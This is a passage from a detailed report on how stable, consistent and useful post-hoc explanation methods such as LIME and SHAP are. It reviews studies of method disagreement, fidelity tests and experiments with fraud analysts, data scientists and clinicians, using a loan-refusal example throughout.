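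One version of LIME avoids random sampling by using training records in place of perturbations. It gives the same explanation every time, but the explanation may be poor where there are few training records. *OptiLIME* (2020) therefore looks for the most stable explanation that still fits the model well. It measures fit by R², the share of the variation in the model's output near the applicant that the surrogate reproduces.

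Yaacov and colleagues measured VSI in their 2026 study of business processes. They used 22 datasets drawn from nine logs of real processes. On each dataset they trained two models, a neural network and XGBoost, a boosted-tree model. For each dataset they sampled ten cases that the model had predicted correctly, then explained each case ten times with different seeds. Each explanation consisted of the top-ranked events, added one at a time until they were enough to determine the prediction. The table shows their VSI scores averaged over the datasets.

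| Model | Datasets | LIME | Kernel SHAP | Yaacov and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | All 22 | 0.67 | Incomplete | 0.88 |
| Neural network | The 10 that Kernel SHAP completed | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| XGBoost | All 22 | 0.87 | Incomplete | 0.88 |
| XGBoost | The 10 that Kernel SHAP completed | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.83 |

Kernel SHAP ran out of memory on 12 datasets with both models, even with settings meant to save memory. Where it finished, it was the most stable method for XGBoost and the least stable for the neural network. Its average for the neural network combines scores of at least 0.78 on seven datasets with scores between 0.23 and 0.34 on the other three, which had more than 300 types of event.

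These scores also need correcting for the length of the explanations. On one dataset of 696 cases, LIME's explanations of the neural network contained 89 percent of the events in a case, and their VSI was 0.83. Random selections of that size would score about 0.89, so LIME's selections were no more consistent than chance. Kernel SHAP scored 0.34 on the same dataset, but its explanations contained 14 percent of the events, where random selections would score about 0.14. A buyer comparing the raw scores would wrongly prefer LIME. The study also leaves out mistaken predictions, which a fraud analyst has most reason to investigate.

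### Explaining nearly identical inputs

Two applicants with almost the same file would expect their refusal letters to give similar reasons. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, introduced a measure for this, the local Lipschitz estimate:

L(x) = the largest value of ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖ over inputs x′ close to x.

Here e(x) is the list of attributions for x, and the bars denote the size of a difference. If two applicants' files differ by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 and their attributions differ by 0.15, the ratio is 15. The acceptable value depends on the use, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used the measure only to compare methods.

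Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested LIME and SHAP on a simple dataset with two features. Both methods gave stable explanations of a linear classifier. For a small neural network, their explanations varied considerably between neighbouring points, and the two methods often contradicted each other. In another test, the researchers added slight noise to images of handwritten digits. The noise barely affected the network's predicted probability, but it changed the explanations, some of LIME's dramatically. Overall, model-agnostic methods were less robust than gradient-based methods, which use the derivatives of a neural network's output with respect to its inputs.

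That comparison is less certain than the finding that explanations can change sharply between similar inputs. The measure includes LIME's sampling noise, which exaggerates LIME's sensitivity to the input. If two runs on the same applicant differ by 0.02, a change of 0.01 in the input can give a ratio of 2 from noise alone. On the other hand, because LIME and SHAP were slower, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola allowed them only 40 evaluations in the search for the worst neighbour, against 200 for the other methods. A shorter search is less likely to find the worst case, so it may understate the instability of both methods.

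The measure also cannot show whether the method or the model caused a change. If the lender's model raises its risk estimate sharply at a debt of £10,000, applicants who owe £9,990 and £10,010 should receive different explanations. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (2022) proves a related limit for exact SHAP values. If the model's output changes by at most L times the distance between two inputs with d features, the attributions change by at most 2√d · L times that distance, or about 7L times for 12 features. The limit is therefore tighter for smoother models, but it does not cover the sampling error in Kernel SHAP.

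Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola discuss whether an explanation should be stable when the model is not. They suggest that someone debugging a model needs to see its erratic influences, while someone studying the underlying phenomenon needs the influences that hold across similar cases. In the lending example, the engineer and the refused applicant both need to know about the jump at £10,000. A smoother explanation would look more consistent but hide the reason for the refusal.

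*RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents a test suite for clinical models, including a check that addresses the same concern about similar patients. The check calculates the share of patients whose most important feature is among the three most important features overall, and requires at least 0.80. XGBoost, trained on a synthetic cohort of 10,000 patients and tested on 2,000 of them, scored 0.86, so the most important feature was outside the overall top three for about 280 patients. Six real datasets, with between 303 and 99,492 records, also passed. The explanations for the synthetic cohort came from TreeSHAP, which does not sample subsets, so its score is little evidence of how stable LIME or Kernel SHAP is.

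This check does not compare similar patients. A method that returned the same feature for everyone would score a perfect 1, while a model that correctly relied on unusual features for unusual patients could fail. Bellibatlu and colleagues say that the check measures self-consistency, not faithfulness to the model. Their synthetic-cohort model passed it but failed a separate test of its decisions, because changes such as random noise and slightly rescaled ages reversed 6.4 percent of decisions on average, above the 5 percent limit.

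### Stability depends on the model and the method together

Elangovan and Ting (2026) argue in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* that any claim that a model's explanations are stable has to specify the explanation method, just as a claim of statistical significance has to specify the test.

Their evidence comes from three neural networks that classify chest X-rays. For each image, they compared the regions an explanation highlighted before and after fine-tuning, a later stage of training. They used 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly both times. The table shows the overlap, which is the area highlighted both times divided by the area highlighted at least once.

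| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 is the most stable network under LayerCAM, and DenseNet201 is the most stable under Grad-CAM++. ResNet50V2 is the least stable under both, so only part of the ranking reverses. Both methods are gradient-based, so the experiment does not test LIME or Kernel SHAP. Fine-tuning changed the networks, so some of the change in the highlighted regions may accurately reflect what they learned.

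Yaacov and colleagues' results support the same claim for a model-agnostic method. On one dataset, LIME's VSI was 0.28 for the neural network and 0.85 for XGBoost. Across all 22 datasets, the correlation between LIME's scores for the two models was only 0.43. A lender that switches to another kind of model therefore has to test LIME's stability again.

The dataset also matters, which is a reason for each lender to run its own tests. *Explainable AI for Credit Risk Assessment*, a master's thesis by Alkhyeli (2023), adds such tests to the usual workflow. They measure how stable SHAP and LIME are across repeated random samples, how well their weights discriminate, and how far the two methods agree. Alkhyeli obtained benchmarks by applying the tests to five binary classification cases based on credit-risk datasets, and built the tests into a web application that helps a model builder choose between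 the methods. Alkhyeli treats a poor result as a warning about one method on one dataset, and contradictory results as a possible sign of problems in the data, which a lender could investigate before launch.

### How often methods disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) is the most detailed study of disagreement. It began with interviews of 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies who regularly used methods such as LIME and SHAP. Of these, 22 almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. One participant described a loan denial in which bankruptcy counted towards the denial in one explanation and against it in another.

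In the interviews, participants also described what they counted as disagreement between explanations. They usually looked at the top five to ten features. Besides a different set of top features, 19 counted a difference in direction as disagreement, 18 a difference in order, and 16 a different ranking of particular features they cared about, such as salary and credit score. All but one thought the numbers themselves were not comparable across methods, because LIME produces regression coefficients and SHAP produces shares of a prediction.

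Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. The simplest is feature agreement:

feature agreement = (number of features in both top-k lists) / k.

Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists. Sign agreement requires the same direction, and signed rank agreement requires both. The other two measures compare how the methods order a chosen set of features. One uses rank correlation, and the other uses the share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order. If one method lists missed payments, debt and income, and another lists debt, missed payments and age, feature agreement is 0.67 but rank agreement is 0.

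None of these measures shows which explanation is right, or whether either is. Some are also hard to interpret when a model has few features. In the COMPAS dataset, for example, the models use seven features to predict whether a criminal defendant has a high risk score. Any two top-five lists drawn from seven features have at least three in common, so feature agreement cannot fall below 0.6, and it averages 0.71 for random lists.

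Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient-based methods. They used two tabular datasets, COMPAS with 4,937 defendants and a German dataset of 1,000 loan applicants with 20 features, as well as a collection of news sentences and photographs. The models for the tabular datasets were logistic regression, a neural network, a random forest and boosted trees. They used one neural network for the text and another for the photographs.

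- On COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings for some of the neural network's predictions, so features near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other.
- On the German loan data, disagreement was generally stronger than on COMPAS, perhaps because there were more features to rank.
- On news sentences, rank agreement over the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs.
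- On photographs divided into patches, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90 and a feature agreement of 0.95. Two gradient-based methods that ranked individual pixels had a correlation of only 0.001.

Sampling noise does not explain most of this disagreement. Krishna and colleagues increased the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing much, and on COMPAS they evaluated all 128 subsets of features, so the Shapley values were exact. They suggest that complex models make disagreement worse, since explanations disagreed about as much for the neural network as for logistic regression, or more.

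Two correct explanations can also disagree because they measure different things. Suppose a scorecard adds 1 point of risk for every percent of income spent on debt repayments and 4 points for every missed payment. Compared with the average customer, an applicant spends 20 percentage points more of their income on repayments and has one more missed payment. A method that reports the effect of one more unit gives repayments 1 and missed payments 4. A method that reports contributions relative to the average gives repayments 20 and missed payments 4. The two methods rank the features in opposite order, though both results follow exactly from the scorecard.

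### How data scientists resolve conflicts

Krishna and colleagues then asked 25 people, 13 from universities and 12 from companies, to compare explanations of the neural network trained on COMPAS. Each participant saw five pairs of explanations, each pair produced by two methods for the same prediction. In 68 percent of responses, participants judged that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. The researchers had chosen the pairs to show various levels of agreement, so that figure does not estimate how common disagreement is in practice.

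Participants who saw any disagreement had to say which explanation they would rely on, if either. They picked Kernel SHAP in 66.7 percent of the conflicts that involved it, and the gradient-based method Gradient × Input in 7.0 percent. Of the reasons they gave, 33 percent were that one method was inherently better because of its theory or publication date, 32 percent were that one explanation matched their intuition, and 23 percent were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data.

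Choosing between explanations by intuition is risky when the purpose is to find a model's faults. In the newsgroup example from the LIME paper, the word "Posting" was an implausible reason to classify a message as atheist, but the classifier did use it. An analyst who preferred the more plausible of two explanations might have discarded the one that exposed the fault.

Finally, participants described their own work, and 14 of the 19 who answered had encountered disagreement between methods. Seven of the 14 resolved it with personal rules, such as choosing the method that was easiest to implement or had the best documentation. Five had no way of resolving it, and two suggested measuring fidelity. The paper's headline figure, that 86 percent used arbitrary rules or did not know what to do, therefore represents 12 people. Later papers sometimes rely on such numbers more than the sample sizes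 justify. Elangovan and Ting, for example, call the study large when they cite its finding that 84 percent encounter conflicts, which comes from the 25 interviews. The samples are too small to estimate how common these habits are, but they show that some experienced users have no tested way to choose between explanations.

### Whether averaging helps

Averaging repeated runs of one method reduces sampling noise, as in the example with 25 seeds, and has much the same effect as one run with more perturbations. But the average hides how much the individual runs varied, so a lender that presents one should also report that variation. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) describes earlier work that combined LIME's varying image explanations into one picture so that viewers would notice the differences less.

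Averaging different methods is harder to justify. In the scorecard example, debt has 20 percent of the total importance and missed payments 80 percent when importance is measured by the effect of one more unit. When it is measured by contributions relative to the average, the shares are 83 and 17 percent. The mean is 52 and 48 percent, which suggests that the two features matter about equally, although neither method gave that result. The problem is worse when the signs differ. If one method gives bankruptcy +0.10 and another gives it −0.10, the average is zero, and bankruptcy looks irrelevant even though the methods disagree about the direction of its effect.

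Elangovan and Ting similarly object to aggregation because a clinician cannot tell from a combined score which of two conflicting conclusions to follow. They prefer models whose explanations are stable under several methods. This criterion could help a hospital choose between equally accurate networks, but agreement alone is weak evidence that the explanations are accurate, because unrealistic perturbations can cause the same error in both LIME and Kernel SHAP.

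*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead changes the model, making agreement between explanation methods one of the goals of training so that developers can control how much the methods disagree. If the resulting model is simpler and nearly as accurate, this is an improvement, because explanations of simple models are easier to trust. But because the model was trained to produce agreement, that agreement is no longer independent evidence that the explanations are right, and developers would need a separate test of fidelity.

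In production, the lender can treat disagreement between methods as a warning. It could send a case to a specialist when two methods give opposite signs for a major feature, and leave two features unranked when the methods order them differently. This keeps the conflict visible and requires only a second explanation, but it misses mistakes that both methods make.

### Comparing an explanation with known model behaviour

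Fidelity is easiest to test on a model whose workings the experimenter can read. The experimenter works out the correct attributions from the model itself, then measures how close the explanation comes. A common measure is cosine similarity:

cosine similarity = Σ aᵢeᵢ / ( √Σaᵢ² · √Σeᵢ² ),

where a is the list of correct attributions and e is the explanation. It equals 1 when the two lists are proportional and −1 when they are exactly opposite.

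*Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) used this approach to test LIME, SHAP and a third method on logistic regression and naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier. LIME was the least robust of the three but the most accurate, both by cosine similarity and by the straight-line distance between the lists. SHAP was the most robust by the local Lipschitz measure. A lender that chose its method only for stability could therefore get less accurate explanations.

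An explanation can have a high cosine similarity with the correct coefficients and still be seriously wrong. In Garreau and von Luxburg's experiment with the model 10x₁ − 10x₂, LIME's average weights of 11.4 and −4.1 have a cosine similarity of 0.90 with the correct coefficients, although they make x₂ look only about a third as important as x₁. The score also depends on what the experimenter counts as correct. For the scorecard above, that could be the effect of one more unit or the contribution relative to the average, and a different method would score better under each choice. Even a good score applies only to models like those tested, because a method that works on logistic regression may fail on a neural network with many interactions.

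When researchers can't interpret a model's internals, they have to test explanations against its outputs. Yaacov and colleagues added events in order of importance until every case in the dataset that shared those events had the same prediction. A better ranking should need fewer events. On the dataset of 696 cases, their method needed 9 percent of the events to explain the neural network, while Kernel SHAP needed 14 percent and LIME 89 percent. But those cases include 677 different sequences, so even a small set of events may appear in only one case. Such a set passes the test automatically, whether or not the model relied on it.

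Another test removes the features that an explanation ranks highest, retrains the model and measures how much accuracy it loses. Krishna and colleagues point out that people often use post-hoc explanations when they have no access to the model. Even when they can retrain it, the new model may switch to related features, as in the example of income and salary, so the test can make an accurate explanation of the original model look wrong.

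According to earlier research that Krishna and colleagues cite, a model's owner can also deliberately make LIME and SHAP explanations misleading, so an outside auditor should not rely on them alone.

The lender can run a more useful test on its own data by training a readable scorecard on past loans, explaining the scorecard with LIME or Kernel SHAP at the settings it plans to use, and comparing the explanations with the scorecard's actual rules. The test can include pairs of related features, such as income and salary, and a joint effect like the one between missed payments and debt. If the method gets these known cases wrong, the lender has good reason not to use it on a black box. If it passes, the lender can then check individual explanations by changing one feature at a time and rerunning the black box.

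## Experiments with people who use the explanations

An explanation can be faithful and stable and still not help the person who reads it. To measure its benefit, researchers must compare people who see the explanation with people who see only the model's prediction, because the prediction may account for the whole improvement. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, criticise an earlier experiment for leaving out this comparison. In that experiment, five anaesthetists were better at judging the risk of low blood oxygen in past operations with a system that included SHAP explanations than with their own knowledge alone. Nobody tested the system without the explanations, so its risk scores alone may have produced the improvement.

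### Preference, confidence and understanding

In many studies, researchers ask people what they think of explanations, which is easier than measuring their decisions. A loan officer may like a chart because it matches his own view, feel more confident after reading it and correctly name its three longest bars, but still approve the same bad loans as before.

Doctors often rate SHAP favourably. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that SHAP-based reports increased their trust in a model that classifies heartbeats, and nine said they would be comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid. The survey did not measure whether their diagnoses improved, so it does not show whether the extra trust was deserved. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* reports interviews with cardiovascular professionals, many of whom liked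 SHAP because its explanations matched their clinical experience. That match makes the explanations plausible, but not necessarily faithful to the model. *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery* reports good ratings from five clinicians but warns that the ratings are not evidence of clinical benefit.

Other experts were more divided. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of explanations under European data protection law, some participants called SHAP charts "somewhat useful" and others "uninformative", and two thought the charts could mislead. Ten software experts in *Reducing Labeling Effort in Architecture Technical Debt Detection through Active Learning* (2026) rated LIME higher for confidence and fairness, but SHAP higher for informativeness.

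Voluntary use is better evidence than a rating because it takes people time. According to *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling*, 82 of 156 nurses regularly looked at the SHAP explanations in a working scheduling system. Nurses who looked more often were more satisfied (correlation 0.46). But satisfied nurses may have been more willing to look, and the researchers did not test whether anyone read the charts correctly.

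*Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues, 2023) tested how well people understood explanations. The study used a neural network that sorted Boston homes into three price classes. Of the 46 participants, all with technical backgrounds, 24 saw LIME explanations and 22 saw Kernel SHAP explanations. The researchers hid the feature names because people in a trial run had relied on their own ideas about factors such as crime rates instead of reading the charts.

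Participants then predicted the network's output for new homes, including homes that it misclassified. They were right in 20 of 48 attempts (42 percent) with LIME and 15 of 44 (34 percent) with SHAP, where guessing among three classes would give 33 percent. After seeing further explanations of misclassified homes and of homes near the boundary between classes, they were right 65 percent of the time with LIME and 52 percent with SHAP. Such examples may be worth adding to staff training, but participants answered the same questions about the same homes both times, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

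People's confidence in their understanding did not reliably predict their scores. Of 20 participants asked to compare two tasks, 15 found the second easier, but none of the 15 answered its questions correctly. Confidence matched scores among SHAP users but not among LIME users.

Jalali and colleagues also conclude that LIME and SHAP are equally comprehensible, because their average scores, 11.4 for LIME and 13.7 for SHAP, did not differ significantly. The data do not support so strong a claim, because a 95 percent confidence interval calculated from their test result runs from a 0.7-point lead for LIME to a 5.3-point lead for SHAP. SHAP may therefore be considerably easier to understand. The experiment also cannot show how well people would have done without explanations, since every participant saw them.

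### Finding faults in data and models

In exploratory use, an explanation is valuable if it helps an analyst notice that something is wrong. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Interpreting Interpretability*. They asked six data scientists about common problems in their work, planted those problems in US census data, and trained models on it to predict who earned more than $50,000 in 1994. For example, they replaced the ages of a tenth of the high earners with 38, the average age in the data, as a careless analyst might do with missing values. The models then predicted unusually high incomes at that age.

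In one study, eleven data scientists at a large technology company each received the data, a trained model and one explanation tool. Six used a generalised additive model, a readable model with one curve per feature. Five used SHAP to explain boosted trees. The SHAP library has a fast routine for such trees, so the study provides evidence about how people read SHAP charts, not about the quality of Kernel SHAP's estimates.

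| Planted problem | What there was to notice | Noticed by |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values filled with the average | Predictions jump at age 38 | 4 of 11 |
| Old data | A model trained on 1994 data may not work today | 10 of 11 |
| One category under several names | "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt." | 1 of 11 |
| The same information in two features | Education appears twice, which splits its importance | 3 of 11 |
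| Arbitrary ranges | Weekly hours grouped as 0–30, 30–60, 60–90 and over 90 | 3 of 11 |
| Too few cases for debugging | Twenty errors are not enough to show how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |

Kaur and colleagues counted participants as noticing a problem if they mentioned any confusion, suspicion or need for more tests, and asked questions that directed them to the affected features. Even so, participants noticed the four problems that concerned particular features only 11 out of 44 times. They still rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average.

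Some participants used the charts to explain away a fault. One who saw the jump at age 38 wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another compared average incomes in the raw data, found that they matched SHAP's results for age, and gave the highest possible confidence ratings. That check could not have revealed the fault, because the raw data also contained the false ages. Several participants also trusted the tools because they were public and widely used.

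Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared the most important. They were less confident than the others that the model was reasonable, but they were no more likely to express suspicion and rated the model as equally ready to deploy. Across all groups, about two thirds rated the model favourably for deployment. Only 5.6 percent accurately described what the scores in a local explanation meant, while 55 percent did not understand them at all. People with more machine-learning experience were more cautious about deployment.

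These results show that an explanation tool does not reliably lead data scientists to faults, even when they know how to build models. No group worked without a tool, so the results do not show that the tools made anyone worse at finding faults. Participants also had only one session, with data that most did not know well. A data scientist who spends weeks on her own company's loan records may be more likely to recognise an odd result.

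A case study at MIT Lincoln Laboratory shows how explanations can start an investigation. *More Questions than Answers?* (Suh, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes adding SHAP and LIME to a tool that classifies Python files by whether they contain machine-learning code. The tool highlighted the words that influenced the classifier. One user asked whether the classifier should rely on words like "def" and "print", which appear in most Python programs.

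The tool worked less well for cybersecurity analysts checking file after file. They found inspecting highlighted words burdensome and were confused when SHAP and LIME contradicted each other. Some also expected the explanations to retrain the classifier and correct its mistakes. Suh and colleagues based these impressions on demonstrations to users and had not yet done a formal evaluation, so it is unclear how common these problems are.

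### Two experiments with fraud analysts

The most direct evidence about routine decisions comes from two experiments at a large online retailer. A random forest scores each transaction for fraud. The retailer automatically approves most low-risk transactions and rejects most high-risk ones, and professional analysts review the rest. Both experiments therefore concern the cases where the model's predictions are least certain.

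Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, had three analysts review 1,300 past transactions in stages. For 200 transactions, the analysts saw only the transaction data, and for another 200 they also saw the model's score. For the remaining 900, they saw the data, the score and an explanation from LIME, TreeSHAP or TreeInterpreter, with 300 for each method. Every explanation listed the six features with the largest contributions. Only LIME is model-agnostic, as the other two methods use the structure of the trees.

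Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same three analysts, who had not seen the transactions before, and made it more realistic in several ways.

- Half of the transactions in the first experiment were fraudulent. The new experiment used the actual rate, 15 percent.
- Analysts could escalate a doubtful transaction to a senior colleague, as they can at work, instead of having to accept or decline it.
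- Each condition had 500 transactions.
- Two extra conditions used fake explanations. One listed random features, and the other listed irrelevant details such as the seconds in the time of purchase.
- The main measure was lost revenue instead of accuracy.

The revenue measure accounts for the different costs of mistakes. Amarasinghe and colleagues assumed that a customer's future business is worth three times the current order, so a legitimate $100 order is worth $400 in total. If an analyst blocks it, the retailer has a 50 percent chance of losing the sale and a 10 percent chance of losing the future business, for an expected loss of $80. Approving a fraudulent $100 order costs $300. The formula is therefore

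share of revenue lost = (0.8 × value of legitimate orders blocked + 3 × value of frauds approved) / (4 × value of all legitimate orders).

The table shows the results of both experiments. In the second, each escalation added ten minutes to the decision time.

| What analysts saw | Accuracy, Jesus and colleagues | Seconds | Accuracy, Amarasinghe and colleagues | Seconds | Revenue lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
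| Data only | 62.0% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 79.2 | 9.5% |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 51.3 | 8.9% |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 | 83.2% | 57.7 | 11.6% |
| Data, score and TreeSHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 | 81.9% | 67.3 | 9.7% |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 | 80.9% | 65.6 | 10.0% |
| Data, score and random features | | | 82.7% | 56.3 | 9.0% |
| Data, score and irrelevant features | | | 81.2% | 62.2 | 9.7% |

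In the experiment by Jesus and colleagues, the score made analysts faster but less accurate, and explanations appeared to recover much of the lost accuracy. In the repeat, the score made analysts faster and more accurate, and explanations added no measurable benefit. TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter slowed analysts by 16 and 14 seconds per transaction, and LIME by 6 seconds, though LIME's delay was not statistically significant. Fake explanations led to much the same accuracy and revenue as real ones.

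### Why the conclusion changed

Amarasinghe and colleagues say the earlier experiment, by Jesus and colleagues, found that explanations significantly improved accuracy. But Jesus and colleagues report that no explanation method was significantly more accurate than the score alone, so the two experiments' results on explanations differ less than Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest. The score's effect reversed more clearly, lowering accuracy by 11 points in one experiment and raising it by almost 6 in the other.

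The unrealistic fraud rate may have contributed. Analysts who expect mostly legitimate orders will approve too many when half are fraudulent, and Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that this expectation hurt performance. The fraud rate also affects accuracy even if analysts behave the same way. With the score, analysts in the second experiment caught 49 percent of frauds and wrongly blocked 12 percent of legitimate orders. This gives 82 percent accuracy when 15 percent of orders are fraudulent, but only 69 percent when half are.

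However, this arithmetic does not explain why the score helped in one experiment and hurt in the other. At a 50 percent fraud rate, the score would still come out ahead in the second experiment, by 69 to 65 percent. Chance may partly explain the difference, since Jesus and colleagues had only 200 transactions in each of the two conditions. The drop in accuracy had a p-value of 0.08, which was significant only because they set the threshold at 0.10.

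Ranking the methods by accuracy alone would also have been misleading. At the actual fraud rate, an analyst who approved every order would be 85 percent accurate, better than any group in the experiment. In the second experiment, analysts who saw LIME were the most accurate but also lost the most revenue, though the difference in revenue was not significant. They blocked fewer legitimate orders but caught only 39 percent of frauds, compared with 49 percent for those who saw only the score.

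The analysts' confidence was no better a guide. They said they were sure of their decision in 24 percent of cases with the score alone, 27 percent with TreeSHAP, 33 percent with TreeInterpreter and 36 percent with LIME. The same analysts had liked LIME least in the first experiment, possibly because its explanations varied so little, with one feature appearing in 90 percent of them. They gave the fake explanations low marks for information quality but made about equally good decisions with them.

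In both experiments, analysts saw the conditions in a fixed order, starting with the data alone and ending with explanations, so practice could have affected the comparisons. In the repeat, they saw TreeSHAP before the other explanation methods, which may have made it look slower, since they seemed to get better at ignoring explanations as they went on. They received no feedback on their decisions, so they could not learn when an explanation deserved attention. In interviews, some admitted checking the listed feature values more carefully than they might at work.

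### How large an effect the experiments could have missed

Jesus and colleagues chose their sample size to detect differences of 15 percentage points. A rough 95 percent confidence interval for the difference in accuracy between LIME and the score alone runs from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 16. The results are therefore consistent with either no benefit from LIME or a very large one.

The repeat experiment is more precise, with a corresponding interval for LIME that runs from a loss of 4 points in accuracy to a gain of 6. At least under these conditions, that rules out the large improvements that the first experiment left open. A smaller but useful improvement is still possible, since a retailer that reviews 100,000 transactions a year would make 3,000 more correct decisions if accuracy rose by 3 points.

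The results for catching fraud are much less certain, because each condition contained only about 75 fraudulent transactions. LIME's effect on the share of frauds caught could be anything from a fall of 26 percentage points to a rise of 5. All these intervals treat the decisions as independent, but only three analysts made them, so the uncertainty about how other analysts would respond is greater. The finding that two of the explanation methods slowed the analysts is more certain, and it held when Amarasinghe and colleagues adjusted for differences between analysts.

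A company could run a more precise trial with three analysts. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 82 to 85 percent, they would need to review about 2,400 transactions with the score alone and 2,400 with the score and an explanation. At a minute per transaction, this would take each analyst about 27 hours. The company should randomly assign one of the two conditions to each transaction, so that practice affects both equally. It should also measure the cost of errors, since accuracy can rise even when analysts approve more fraud.

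### Evidence from medicine and laboratory tasks

Results from other fields are also mixed. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a review, describes an experiment in which people working with a model did better than the model alone. Explanations of single predictions did not significantly improve people's performance compared with showing only the model's confidence, and did not significantly change their trust in the model.

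Laboratory tasks can differ from production in ways that affect the result. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) describes an experiment in which paid online participants each made 15 decisions with a model's help. Simple models could exceed 95 percent accuracy on the task, but people in an earlier test got slightly less than 70 percent right, so the researchers limited the model's training until it was about as accurate as people. Participants therefore had good reason to question the model's advice. A company would normally deploy the more accurate model, and its staff would have far fewer errors to catch.

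*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a research review, found that clinicians performed substantially worse when a system gave them wrong recommendations, and that they often could not tell these from right ones. Explanations often increased trust in accurate systems and reduced it in error-prone ones, but they occasionally made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. A hospital testing explanations therefore needs to include enough cases where the model is wrong to see whether doctors with explanations overrule it more often than doctors who see only its recommendation.

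## How organisations use the methods

Researchers showed analysts the explanations in the fraud experiments, but a company must decide who sees them. Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2020) studied these decisions in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* by interviewing about fifty people from some thirty organisations. They found that explanations mainly served engineers checking their own models and seldom reached the people affected by the models' decisions.

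### The 2020 interviews

The first group was about twenty data scientists at technology and financial companies whose teams did not yet use explanation tools. Most struggled to find out why a model did badly on certain inputs, and one wondered whether 5 of a model's 60 features would work equally well. One organisation could measure how far each feature had drifted since training but could not tell which drifting features affected the model. Others wanted reasons to give customers for underwriting decisions or in reply to complaints. Financial companies also wanted help with internal audits, in which risk and legal teams review each model.

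Bhatt and colleagues asked the second group, about thirty people from around twenty organisations, what they had deployed. Their paper lists eight of these uses.

| Field | Model's task | Type of explanation | Who used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Loan repayment | Feature attribution | Loan officers |
| Insurance | Risk assessment | Feature attribution | Risk analysts |
| Content moderation | Malicious reviews | Feature attribution | Content moderators |
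| Finance | Cash distribution | Feature attribution | Engineers |
| Facial recognition | Smile detection | Feature attribution | Engineers |
| Content moderation | Sentiment analysis | Feature attribution | Quality-assurance engineers |
| Healthcare | Access to Medicare | Counterfactual | Engineers |
| Content moderation | Object detection | Smallest change that fools the model | Quality-assurance engineers |

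Six of the eight cases used feature attributions, and Shapley values were the most common kind in the study. Engineers used the explanations in five cases and other staff in three. Nobody in the second group reported deploying a global explanation method.

The table is better evidence of demand for attributions than of demand for model-agnostic methods. For example, the smile detector's engineers used heatmaps calculated from the network's internal gradients. The Medicare project, however, queried its model as a black box to find errors in people's applications and changes that would correct them. Its developers had to speed up the original search, and they let experts rule out impossible changes. The developers also compared the robustness of different models using the average distance from an application to its counterfactual.

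In all three cases where loan officers, risk analysts or moderators read the attributions, the organisation compared explanations by completeness, which requires the attributions to sum to the difference between the model's output and a baseline output. Kernel SHAP always meets this requirement. An organisation that checks only completeness does not learn whether the explanations help its loan officers make better decisions.

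The sample was not neutral. Most organisations in the second group belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice for AI, and three of the researchers worked there. Fiddler Labs, which sells software for monitoring and explaining models, led the interviews with the first group, and one of its employees was a co-author. Two other co-authors had helped develop the counterfactual method that the Medicare project adapted. About half the organisations in the second group were academic or non-profit. Such organisations were probably more willing than most to explain their models to the public, so explanations may have reached affected people even less often at other organisations.

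### A credit-risk model in use

The study's most detailed lending example is a company identified as Organisation A, which explains credit-risk models for financial institutions. An institution's data scientists first train a model to the accuracy they want. Risk analysts then stress-test it and review Shapley values to see whether it relies on the features a person would use. After launch, loan officers check the model's outputs and decide whether to override them, and Organisation A generates Shapley values for the decisions.

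The institution's customer-support staff can use these values to tell people what went into a decision. The staff see the direction of each feature's effect and its share of the total, with signs ignored. For the applicant at the start of this report, missed payments contributed 25 points, debt 20 and long employment minus 3. Without signs, these add up to 48, so the shares are 52, 42 and 6 percent.

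The percentages describe how the method divided the gap between this applicant's estimated risk and the average for the background data, so it would be misleading to say that missed payments decided 52 percent of the outcome. Another applicant whose contributions were a tenth as large would have the same percentages, but his estimated risk would be 4.2 points above average instead of 42. Staff therefore need to see the size of the gap as well as the percentages.

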